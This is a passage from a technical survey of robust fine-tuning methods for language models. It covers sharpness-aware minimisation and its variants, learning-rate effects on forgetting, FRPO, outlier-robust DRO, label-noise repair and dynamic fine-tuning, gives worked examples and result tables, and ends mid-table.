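Training with any of the four losses nearly eliminated the attack used in training, so the losses differ mainly in their effects on other attacks and on general ability. Chi-squared weights preserved the most benchmark accuracy, while the Rockafellar–Uryasev form did best against character edits with a third of the computation. CVaR over the largest two was never the best choice. But each column comes from a single training run, and three runs of one matching method on OLMo gave attack success rates between 1% and 8%. The results are a reason to try the Rockafellar–Uryasev form when computation is limited, but they do not establish a ranking of the four losses.

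## Training against worst-case changes in the weights

A model's weights often change after training, when developers fine-tune it for another task or quantise it (round the weights to a few bits each to save memory). Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a model to keep its loss low when the weights move slightly. Foret and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to improve accuracy on new data, and other researchers have since used it to limit the damage from later changes to the weights. SAM's objective is $\min_\theta \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon)$, which minimises the highest average training loss $L$ within a distance $\rho$ of the weights $\theta$. In practice, SAM approximates the inner maximisation with a single gradient step.

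### The two-gradient update

Over a short distance, the loss changes by about $g \cdot \epsilon$, where $g$ is the gradient at the current weights. Among all vectors of length $\rho$, the one that points along $g$ makes this product largest. The approximate worst case is therefore

$$\epsilon = \rho \, \frac{g}{\|g\|},$$

and it raises the loss by about $\rho\|g\|$. One training step works as follows:

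1. Draw a batch and compute the gradient $g$ at the current weights $\theta$.
2. Move the weights to $\theta + \rho g/\|g\|$.
3. Compute a second gradient $g'$ there, on the same batch.
4. Return to $\theta$ and update it with the second gradient, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g'$.

Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1+a^2)b^2$. The loss is zero wherever $b = 0$, so the minima form the floor of a valley, which narrows as $a$ moves away from zero. At $a = 2$ and $b = 0.1$, the gradient is (0.02, 0.50). With $\rho = 0.1$, SAM computes the gradient at about (2.004, 0.200) instead, where it is (0.08, 1.00). At a learning rate of 0.1, one step from the original point takes ordinary training to (1.998, 0.050) and SAM to (1.992, 0.000).

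Both methods get closer to the floor, but SAM moves four times as far towards the wide part of the valley. The difference grows near the floor, where at $b = 0.001$ the ordinary gradient for $a$ is 0.000002 and SAM's is about 0.02. Ordinary training therefore stops roughly where it reaches the floor, while SAM keeps drifting towards $a = 0$. Changing $b$ by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 at $a = 0$, compared with 0.025 at $a = 2$.

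The fourth step looks odd because it takes the gradient at the perturbed weights but applies it to the original ones. Danskin's theorem would justify this if $\epsilon$ were the exact worst case, but it doesn't cover a one-step estimate. Chen and Zhou (2026) argue in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that the second gradient is usually closer than the first to the direction from the current weights to the highest loss in the neighbourhood, so stepping against it moves the model away from that peak more directly. They prove a version of this for loss surfaces that curve upwards in every direction.

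Their plots of an image classifier's loss also show that the estimate is often rough, and in a simulation it got worse with more uphill steps. Their method, XSAM, occasionally tests combinations of the two directions to find the one with the highest loss. It added only about 1% to SAM's training time on one image model.

### What a flat minimum can protect

The argument that wide valleys in the loss surface help on new data is informal. The loss surface for new examples differs slightly from the one for the training set, and the loss at a point in a wide valley should stay low if the surface shifts a little.

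For later changes to the weights there is a formula. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the damage from a change $\Delta$ as

$$L(\theta + \Delta) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2 \, \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of $\Delta$. The gradient term drops out because long training leaves the average gradient close to zero. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance of 2 in a direction with a curvature of 0.05, the loss rises by 0.1. Halving the curvature halves the damage. Halving the distance cuts it to a quarter, which is the idea behind penalties on distance from the original model.

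In this formula, $L$ is the loss on the *old* data, so it matters when a developer applies SAM. Using SAM during pretraining flattens the pretraining loss, which should help general abilities survive fine-tuning. If the developer uses it during fine-tuning, it flattens the fine-tuning loss and should protect the new skill from later changes to the weights. The formula gives no direct reason to expect SAM during fine-tuning to protect the general abilities that fine-tuning is eroding. However, *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that SAM reduces forgetting when a language model learns several tasks in turn.

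### Cutting the cost with a second low-rank module

SAM's second gradient needs another forward and backward pass, which cannot start until the first is complete, so each step takes about twice as long. SAM must also store a copy of the weights or of the perturbation, which takes a lot of memory when a model has billions of weights.

LoRA reduces the memory problem because it trains only the small matrices $B$ and $A$ in the sum $W_0 + BA$, where $W_0$ is the original weight matrix. The obvious combination, LoRA-SAM, applies SAM to $B$ and $A$, but it still needs both passes. It also explores only part of the neighbourhood, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-LoRA*, point out. Perturbing the two matrices changes the full weight matrix by

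$$B\epsilon_A + \epsilon_B A + \epsilon_B \epsilon_A.$$

The last term was more than 10,000 times smaller than the others in the reported measurements. The remaining terms each contain $B$ or $A$, so LoRA-SAM perturbs the weights only in directions tied to those that fine-tuning already uses.

Bi-LoRA adds a second low-rank module to act as the perturbation:

$$\min_{B_1, A_1} \; \max_{\|B_2 A_2\| \le \rho} \; L(W_0 + B_1 A_1 + B_2 A_2)$$

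1. Compute the loss with both modules in place and run one backward pass.
2. Move $B_1$ and $A_1$ downhill, and $B_2$ and $A_2$ uphill.
3. If the second module's total size across all layers exceeds $\rho$, shrink it.
4. After training, discard the second module.

This saves a pass because the perturbation builds up over many batches, whereas SAM computes a new one for each batch. Liu and colleagues compared it with ordinary LoRA, full fine-tuning and training with random noise in all the weights. The last two columns give averages over four tests of knowledge, reading, code and reasoning.

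| Training | Llama 2-7B, mathematics | Llama 2-7B, code | Llama 3.1-8B, average | Qwen2.5-14B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 58.2 | 24.8 | 49.8 | 64.8 |
| LoRA with random noise | 59.4 | 26.3 | 50.3 | 65.6 |
| LoRA-SAM | 59.2 | 26.6 | 50.6 | 65.6 |
| Bi-LoRA | 60.3 | 27.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 59.7 | 33.1 | 50.5 | – |

Random noise did about as well as LoRA-SAM while using half as many gradient computations, so most of LoRA-SAM's gain may not depend on finding a worst case. Bi-LoRA added up to about another point. The uphill movement seems to matter in Bi-LoRA, because a version in which both modules moved downhill averaged only 49.9 on Llama 3.1-8B. The gains are still modest. Bi-LoRA's 2.5-point lead over LoRA on Llama 2-7B amounts to about four of the code test's 164 problems, and full fine-tuning stayed well ahead.

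### Training a few layers at a time

Sparse-layer SAM (SL-SAM), the method of Cheng and colleagues, samples a subset of layers at each step, computes both gradients only for those layers and leaves the rest unchanged. Layers with large gradients are more likely to be selected, but every layer must have some chance. When the researchers always picked the layers with the largest gradients, 137 of an image model's 200 layers were never selected during a whole pass over the data, and training failed.

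On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SL-SAM averaged 59.36 over eight tests, compared with 59.29 for full SAM and 59.04 for ordinary fine-tuning. Nearly all of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning came from one test of whether one text follows from another, where SL-SAM answered seven more of 277 questions correctly. Gains and losses on the other seven tests roughly cancelled out. Results on smaller models are somewhat better evidence for SAM itself. Across eight language tasks, RoBERTa averaged 86.0 with ordinary fine-tuning, 86.9 with SAM and 86.8 with SL-SAM.

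On the Llama model, SL-SAM took 20.5% less time and used 7.6% less memory than full SAM. Cheng and colleagues give times for ordinary training only on a small image model, where SL-SAM took 67% longer than ordinary training, even though its two passes together computed gradients for fewer weights than one ordinary pass. Both forward passes still run through the whole network, and the backward passes must carry the error signal through unselected layers to reach earlier ones.

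| Method and model | Change in score | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-SAM, Llama 3.1-8B | +0.8 | 2.15 times | +1% |
| Bi-LoRA, Llama 3.1-8B | +1.4 | 1.09 times | +3% |
| Full SAM, image model | +0.4 | 1.95 times | about the same |
| SL-SAM, image model | +0.3 | 1.67 times | −9% |

The first two rows compare each method with ordinary LoRA and the last two with ordinary training of all the weights. Scores for the image model are accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled photographs.

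### SAM without backward passes

Zeroth-order methods estimate gradients from forward passes alone, so they need little more memory than running the model. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Order Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, combine this with SAM in a method called ZOSA. It draws $m$ random vectors $u_i$ whose entries are all 1 or −1, and measures how much a small step along each changes the loss:

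$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{L(\theta + \mu u_i) - L(\theta)}{\mu} \, u_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the size of the step. The method moves uphill along $\hat{g}$, estimates the gradient again with new random vectors, then returns to the original weights and updates them. Each training step therefore takes $2(m+1)$ forward passes. The estimate also gets noisier as the number of trained parameters grows, which is a serious obstacle for a model with billions of weights.

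Fu and colleagues avoided that obstacle by freezing the language model and training only a prompt made of 200 to 1,000 numbers. With 1,000 numbers, ZOSA averaged 73.4 over six text tasks. An earlier sharpness-aware method without gradients scored 72.7, a standard evolutionary search 71.5 and the model with no tuning 67.4. ZOSA reached only 55.0% on judging whether one text follows from another, where guessing gives about 50%. Cheng and colleagues got 78.0% on that task with ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa, but used far more training examples. The comparisons among gradient-free methods give little indication of how ZOSA would compare with ordinary fine-tuning in accuracy, time or memory.

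### SAM before fine-tuning begins

Watts and colleagues tested the forgetting argument directly. They pretrained models of 20 to 150 million parameters, some with SAM and some with AdamW, the standard optimiser. They then fine-tuned each model on five datasets at many learning rates. They compared runs that had learned the new data equally well, because a model can forget less simply by learning less.

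After fine-tuning on code, the pretraining loss of a 60-million-parameter model had risen by about 0.1 with SAM and 0.5 with AdamW. The gap widened with more pretraining. SAM also reduced forgetting when the researchers compared models with the same pretraining loss, so slower training, which tends to reduce forgetting, does not fully explain its advantage. That advantage was smallest on a general instruction dataset, probably because the data resembled the pretraining text.

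Doubling the computation for pretraining would be very expensive, so they also tried using SAM only in the last tenth of training, while the learning rate was falling. This kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the computation. They then applied it to OLMo-2-1B, a public model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, for a final 50 billion tokens. Before any fine-tuning, the SAM version scored slightly lower on general benchmarks than the ordinary version (42.9 against 43.2). It then lost 31% less performance than the ordinary version when fine-tuned on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on general instructions. It also lost 40% less when quantised to 4 bits.

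The paper is inconsistent about a fourth dataset, on music. Its results section reports greater robustness on all four datasets, but its conclusion states that SAM did not reduce forgetting on the music dataset. Flatter pretraining may therefore not help with every kind of new data.

The curvature formula explained these results only roughly, usually overestimating the loss after fine-tuning, especially for AdamW models with long pretraining. Still, curvature in the direction of fine-tuning was consistently lower in the SAM models, as the explanation requires.

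### Learning rates and catastrophic overtraining

Springer and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining can improve a base model but make the fine-tuned model worse, an effect they called catastrophic overtraining. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace it to the learning rates used in pretraining and fine-tuning.

One study fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters on assistant dialogues at a range of constant learning rates, and tested their general abilities during training. At the same training loss, models trained with higher rates scored lower on these tests, and their internal representations had moved further from those of the original models. Within a single update, lengthening the step reduced the loss by less and less, but the representations kept moving in proportion to the step's length.

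Suppose a short step lowers the loss by 0.10 and shifts the representations by 1 unit, while a step twice as long lowers the loss by 0.15 and shifts them by 2 units. Lowering the loss by 0.30 then takes three short steps, which shift the representations by 3 units, or two long steps, which shift them by 4. Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest learning rate for fine-tuning that does not hurt performance on the new task. But they matched models on training loss, so their experiments do not show how low that rate can go before the model does worse on new examples of the task.

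In pretraining, a low learning rate has the opposite effect. On a quadratic loss with curvature $h$, plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta h$ at each step, so it diverges if $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$. A high learning rate therefore keeps gradient descent out of sharp regions, and lowering the rate lets it settle in them. Language models are trained with more complicated optimisers, but some show a similar pattern. In two models with public checkpoints, sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate fell. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

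Rofin and colleagues tried to confirm the link between falling learning rates and sharpness by continuing SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, with and without a falling learning rate. Contrary to their prediction, sharpness was similar in both runs and declined slightly. They suspect that the runs were too short or that the change of training data disturbed them. The link remains plausible in large models, but this direct test did not confirm it.

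Two experiments on fine-tuned performance support the practical advice. Watts and colleagues found that higher peak learning rates and a shorter final decay both reduced forgetting, even when they made the base model worse. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, removed the decay altogether. Their models' scores changed as follows, relative to the best conventional schedule on each measure:

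| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | −0.8 | +1.1 |

The models that never lowered their learning rate were also in flatter regions. Rofin and colleagues cite this study for a broader link between sharpness and worse performance after fine-tuning, both in and out of distribution. That link is a correlation, and a learning-rate schedule changes much else about a model, so we cannot tell from the scores how much of the gain comes from flatness.

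### The worst case over nearby policies

A small change in the weights may alter the model's answers a great deal or not at all. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, therefore define the neighbourhood by the answers themselves. Their method, FRPO, works in reinforcement learning, where a model is called a policy and training raises its expected reward. It prepares the policy $\pi_\theta$ for later fine-tuning of an unknown kind:

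$$\max_\theta \; \min_{Q:\; \mathbb{E}_x D_{\text{KL}}(Q \| \pi_\theta) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$Q$ is any policy that later training might produce, and $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The last term keeps the policy near its starting point. The limit $\rho$ applies on average over prompts, so $Q$ may differ greatly on some of them.

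The inner minimum has the same exponential solution as a KL ball over training examples. For a fixed temperature $\lambda$, the robust reward on one prompt is

$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big],$$

which gives extra weight to the model's worst answers. Suppose one policy always earns 0.7, and another earns 1 in 80% of its answers and 0 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.8. At $\lambda = 2$ its robust reward is 0.76 and it still wins, but at $\lambda = 0.2$ its robust reward is only 0.32. A small shift in probability could make its bad answers much more common, while no reweighting of its own answers can hurt the first policy.

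FRPO modifies GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. The change needs no extra model computation. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with each method, then used LoRA for ordinary supervised fine-tuning of all of them on code.

| Training before the code stage | Mathematics before | Mathematics after | Code after |
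|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3% | 62.5% |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 10$ | 73.0% | 44.5% | 62.2% |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 2$ | 73.0% | 64.5% | 62.4% |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 73.4% | 53.6% | 61.8% |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 73.4% | 59.3% | 61.7% |

The best FRPO model kept 22 points more mathematical accuracy than the GRPO model and learned code equally well. The dip at $\lambda = 0.5$ suggests that results vary by several points between training runs, so the exact ranking of the $\lambda$ values is doubtful, but every FRPO model retained more accuracy than the GRPO model. The best temperature $\lambda$ also agreed with a rough theoretical rule that $\lambda$ should grow with the spread of the rewards.

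FRPO also preserved safety training better than GRPO did, with Mistral and Qwen models refusing more harmful requests after they were fine-tuned on grade-school mathematics. Adding SAM to GRPO helped too, but less than FRPO, although the researchers tested SAM at only one radius. FRPO can prepare a model only for answers it already has some chance of giving, because those are the only ones sampled in training. It also needs a reward, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning lacks.

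### The parameterisation objection

Defining the neighbourhood by outputs avoids an objection that Dinh and colleagues raised in 2017 against measures of sharpness. Different weights can often produce the same function, but its sharpness depends on which weights the network uses.

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, multiplies its input by $ab$. The correct multiplier is 1, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical outputs, but the worst change of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01 at the first setting and by 0.50 at the second. Large networks can also produce the same outputs with different weights. In LoRA, multiplying $B$ by 10 and dividing $A$ by 10 leaves the product unchanged but changes which perturbations LoRA-SAM covers. Bi-LoRA's objective doesn't have this particular problem, because it limits the size of the product $B_2A_2$.

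The objection is strongest when sharpness is used to explain accuracy on new data, because two settings of the weights that compute the same function have the same test accuracy, no matter how much their sharpness differs. One reply is to use a measure of sharpness that accounts for the scale of the weights. Petzka and colleagues proposed such a measure, relative flatness, in 2021, and later researchers used a simplified version of it for the network's last layer.

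*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that the simplified measure still depends on the parameterisation. A classifier's last layer has one row of weights per class. Adding the same numbers to every row changes all the scores equally, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. But the simplified measure contains the sum of the squared weights, which can change. With two classes and one input feature, rows of 1 and −1 give a sum of 2. Adding 10 to each gives rows of 11 and 9, and a sum of 202.

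Opazo proposes subtracting the average row first, which returns both versions to 1 and −1 and gives the smallest value among all equivalent settings. In 45 paired tests on image and algorithmic models, one training step with the original measure as a penalty made the predictions of equivalent models diverge, but a step with the centred measure did not. Centring removes only this source of ambiguity, and the tests did not involve SAM or language models.

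Opazo also found an error in a published robustness guarantee based on the same measure. The guarantee leaves out the gradients on individual examples because their average is zero, and in one constructed case it underestimates a rise in loss by a factor of more than 210. The forgetting formula of Watts and colleagues has a related limit, because the gradient for one skill may not be near zero even if the average over all pretraining data is. Fine-tuning can therefore damage that skill however flat the average loss is.

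The objection is weaker when the concern is later training, because two sets of weights that compute the same function can respond differently to the same optimiser. If an update adds 0.01 to each weight in the example, the output multiplier rises by about 0.02 from (1, 1) and by about 0.10 from (10, 0.1). Forgetting therefore also depends on the parameterisation, and a sharpness measure has to reflect the parameterisation to predict forgetting. Quantisation needs a different measure. Common 4-bit formats scale each block of weights by its largest value, so multiplying a whole layer by 10 doesn't change the relative rounding error, but SAM with a fixed radius would treat the original and scaled layers differently.

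## When the high-loss examples are wrong

Worst-case reweighting gives more weight to high-loss examples on the assumption that the model still has something to learn from them, but a wrong answer can have just as high a loss. Take the earlier batch with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.8, and suppose the last example gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. Standard fine-tuning gives this example 25% of the weight, while KL weights at $\tau = 1$ give it 78%.

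The problem gets worse as the model improves. If the answer is a single token, a loss of 2.8 means the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 6%. If better knowledge of geography lowers this to 1%, the loss rises to 4.6 and the KL weight to 96%. Similarly, if 5% of a dataset's answers are wrong and have the highest losses, CVaR over the worst tenth trains on a set in which half the answers are wrong.

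### How much damage wrong answers do

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned three models on data with deliberate errors. In some runs, wrong answers replaced correct ones, and in others, the input text contained added typing or grammar errors. The table shows accuracy for the sentiment task and overlap with the correct text for the other two tasks.

| Task and model | Clean data | 20% wrong answers | 30% wrong answers | 40% wrong answers | 40% with typing errors |
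|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| Questions, Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 |
| Translation, Qwen2-0.5B | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 |
| Translation, Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 |

Wrong answers did far more harm than messy inputs, but the exact figures are unreliable: Llama-2's question-answering score was 22 points higher with 40% wrong answers than with 30%. Translation quality hardly fell, even though the wrong translations were unrelated sentences. Random sentences contain no consistent pattern for the model to learn, unlike flipped sentiment labels, which directly oppose the right ones.

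In principle, standard training can tolerate many random errors. If 40% of yes-or-no labels are flipped at random, a model with enough data learns to give the right answer a probability of 60% and still ranks it above the wrong one. DRO removes this advantage. With a chi-squared ball of radius 0.05, the share of flipped labels can range from 29% to 51%, so an even split has the lowest worst-case loss.

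### Trimming the highest losses first

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested whether outliers explain DRO's poor results. They trained small networks on 5,049 records to predict whether people would reoffend. Both CVaR and chi-squared DRO were unstable and less accurate than standard training. They then removed the 1,000 records that standard training fitted worst, and both DRO methods became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, DRO got much worse, while standard training got only slightly worse.

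Their remedy, DORO, changes the usual batch algorithm by one step:

1. Compute the losses in a batch and sort them.
2. Drop the highest fraction $\epsilon$.
3. Apply CVaR or chi-squared weights to the rest and update the model.

With $\epsilon = 0.25$ and CVaR over the worst half, DORO drops the wrong answer from the batch above and gives the other three examples weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67. But if the dropped example had been a correct answer in a rare dialect, DORO would have discarded the kind of example DRO is meant to protect.

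The guarantees for DORO require $\epsilon$ to be at least the true share of outliers, which nobody knows. The chi-squared version is also more sensitive to outliers than the CVaR version. If the fourth moment of the clean losses is bounded, the error due to contamination is proportional to $\epsilon^{3/4}$ for CVaR and $\epsilon^{1/4}$ for chi-squared. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, these factors are 0.03 and 0.32, leaving aside constants. Zhai and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates.

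The table gives test accuracy with 95% confidence intervals for BERT on toxic comments, and for an image model on celebrity faces.

| Training | Comments, average | Comments, worst group | Faces, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0 ± 0.2 | 64.6 ± 2.5 | 53.9 ± 2.0 |
| CVaR | 89.1 ± 0.8 | 63.9 ± 4.4 | 66.4 ± 2.3 |
| CVaR with DORO | 90.5 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 2.1 | 72.2 ± 3.1 |
| Chi-squared | 90.1 ± 0.9 | 65.6 ± 1.5 | 67.8 ± 3.2 |
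| Chi-squared with DORO | 90.1 ± 1.1 | 67.2 ± 2.5 | 68.3 ± 1.8 |

Trimming raised worst-group accuracy in all four comparisons, but most of the intervals overlap. The comparisons also favour DORO slightly, because Zhai and colleagues tuned an extra setting, $\epsilon$, for it. They chose all settings and checkpoints using group labels in the validation data, and found no satisfactory way to choose without those labels.

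On the face images, the best $\epsilon$ was only 0.005, and worst-group accuracy fell at larger values. A value this small is awkward in fine-tuning because DORO rounds the number of dropped examples down, so at $\epsilon = 0.005$ it drops nothing from a batch of fewer than 200.

### Treating contamination and shift separately

DORO's guarantees apply to the model that minimises its objective, and trimming each batch may not find that model. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) make this criticism in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* and give an algorithm with a proof, though for a much simpler class of models.

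In one formulation, an adversary inspects the training sample and replaces a fraction $\epsilon$ of it with anything. The model must then do well on every distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the *clean* distribution, which the developer never sees. Handling both contamination and distribution shift with a single ambiguity set around the contaminated data can be counterproductive. In an earlier formulation that did this, shrinking the allowed shift to zero leaves a variant of CVaR that ignores the examples with the lowest losses and keeps the outliers.

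Their solution applies to linear models whose loss is convex and changes at a rate of at most $\zeta$ as the prediction changes. As with the logistic classifiers discussed earlier, the worst case over a Wasserstein ball then reduces exactly to a penalty on the coefficients $w$:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[\ell(w; x, y)] + \rho\,\zeta\,\|w\|$$

The penalty does not depend on the data, so outliers cannot distort it. The clean average is harder to obtain, because the algorithm needs weighted averages of the inputs at every step and outliers can distort these. The algorithm therefore replaces the ordinary average with a robust estimate that a few extreme points cannot move far.

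The resulting model's objective is within a multiple of $\|w^*\|\,\sigma\,\zeta\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the best possible value, where $w^*$ is the best model and $\sigma$ bounds the spread of the clean inputs. Reducing contamination from 4% to 1% therefore halves the bound. The bound has no separate term for the number of input features, but the amount of data needed grows slightly faster than that number. This guarantee, like the earlier ones for convex losses, does not cover language models.

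### Detecting and replacing wrong answers

A developer can also repair the data before training. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RobustFT*, have the model itself do most of this work:

1. The model answers each training question twice, once directly and once after several rounds of reasoning and self-criticism.
2. A checker compares both answers with the training label. If they are consistent, the example counts as clean.
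3. For each remaining question, the model answers again with a few similar clean examples in its prompt.
4. A reviewer combines this answer with the reasoned one to produce a new label.
5. The method ranks the new labels by the average negative log-likelihood of the answer from step 3 and keeps the better half.
6. Standard fine-tuning uses the clean examples and the new labels that remain.

The researchers corrupted 30%, 50% or 70% of the training labels and fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B with LoRA. The paired figures are accuracies at 30% and 70% corruption.

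| Test | Before training | Standard fine-tuning | RobustFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.3 | 59.5 / 37.3 | 68.2 / 67.6 |
| Biomedical questions (PubMedQA) | 72.0 | 66.4 / 32.8 | 75.8 / 75.0 |
| Reading and arithmetic (Drop) | 87.2 | 85.3 / 66.4 | 90.3 / 87.9 |
| Financial texts (FPB) | 75.5 | 79.7 / 34.9 | 84.4 / 76.2 |

RobustFT prevented the collapse, but most of its gains over the untuned model were at most 3 or 4 points. The last figure is doubtful, because another table in the paper gives 73.2, which is below the untuned model's score.

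Detection by the checker and the final selection mattered most. At 30% corruption, removing the checker lowered the MMLU score from 68.2 to 65.3, the same as before training, and removing the final selection lowered it to 65.7. Removing the reviewer lowered it only to 68.0. A simpler method, in which the model picked out good examples, scored 59.1, no better than training on all the data.

Both important steps favour answers to which the model already assigns high probability, so RobustFT, by Luo and colleagues, moves weight in the opposite direction from DRO. A correct answer that the model cannot produce therefore looks like an error, and RobustFT may replace it with the model's own incorrect answer.

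A high loss can also come from an unfamiliar style. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal et al., 2025) compared human-written solutions to mathematics problems with solutions from a stronger language model. The human solutions were correct but had a higher loss at the start of training. When trained on them, Gemma-2-2B reached at most 17% accuracy and Llama-3.1-8B at most 19%. Both reached about 23% when trained on the model-written solutions. Even model-written solutions with wrong final answers worked better than the human ones, probably because many of their intermediate steps were sound.

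Correctness still mattered when the style was the same. Three models trained on model-written solutions to an arithmetic puzzle reached 34–38% accuracy when the answers were correct and 16–21% when they were wrong. A filter based on loss could therefore discard correct human solutions while keeping wrong solutions written in a style familiar to the model.

### Discounting unlikely tokens

Another group of methods keeps the data and changes the loss on each token. Let $p$ be the model's probability for the token in the example answer, and $z$ that token's logit, the raw score from which the model computes the probability. Raising the logit raises the probability at a rate of $p(1-p)$. The chain rule then gives the gradients of two losses:

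$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -\frac{1}{p}\,p(1-p) = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial(-p)}{\partial z} = -p(1-p)$$

| Probability $p$ | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size for $-\log p$ | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Gradient size for $-p$ | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The gradient of the standard loss with respect to the target token's logit is largest for the least likely tokens. With the $-p$ loss, this gradient is close to zero for those tokens and largest at a probability of one half. This is the opposite of DRO, which adds weight where the loss is high.

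In the earlier example, 70% of the training answers to a prompt are A and 30% are B. DRO moved the model towards B, but the $-p$ loss moves it towards A, because the average loss, $-(0.7\,p_A + 0.3\,p_B)$, is lowest when the model always answers A. Always answering A is ideal if B is a mistake but harmful if B is a valid minority answer.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrived at this loss by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. They show that the SFT gradient equals that of a reinforcement learning method that rewards only the exact example answer and divides the reward by the answer's probability. Rare answers therefore cause very large updates. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), cancels the division by multiplying each token's loss by its probability:

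$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}(p_t) \log p_t$$

The symbol sg means that training treats $p_t$ as a constant when computing the gradient, so the gradient equals that of $-p_t$. Without sg, minimising $-p_t \log p_t$ would lower the probability of any token whose probability is already below 0.37.

The multiplication has to happen token by token. If each token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in a billion, so multiplying by the whole answer's probability leaves almost no gradient. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.75 when trained this way, slightly below its score before training.

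The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training on 100,000 worked solutions.

| Model | Before training | Standard fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

These gains are large, but part of them may come from less random sampling rather than better reasoning. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 1, and DFT concentrates probability on the most likely tokens.

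The result was reversed on a set of factual questions. Standard fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. A fact the model has not learned has a low probability, so DFT barely trains on it.

*Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) extends DFT to whole examples. The method averages each answer's loss over its tokens and calculates how many standard deviations, $\hat{c}$, this average is above the batch mean. At the default setting, the example's weight is $\exp(-\max(0, \hat{c}))$. In the opening batch, the example with a loss of 2.8 is 1.72 standard deviations above the mean, so its weight is 0.18, while the others have weight 1. It gets about 6% of the total weight, compared with 78% under KL weights.

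After 3,000 steps, an optional procedure starts replacing some of the answers whose losses stay highest with answers the model generates. The algorithm does not check the new answers, so it can replace a difficult but correct solution with a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues report that their method consistently beat both standard fine-tuning and DFT in mathematics.

### When the model already knows the task

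Whether an unlikely token is an error or something the model should learn depends on how much the model already knows. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested this by comparing loss functions on tasks that pretraining covers to different degrees. They measured prior knowledge as the average probability a model gives to the tokens in the training answers before fine-tuning. The puzzles in the last row use large letters drawn with keyboard characters.

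| Task and model | Average probability before training | Score with $-\log p$ | Score with $-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1-8B | 0.76 | 6.49 | 10.56 |
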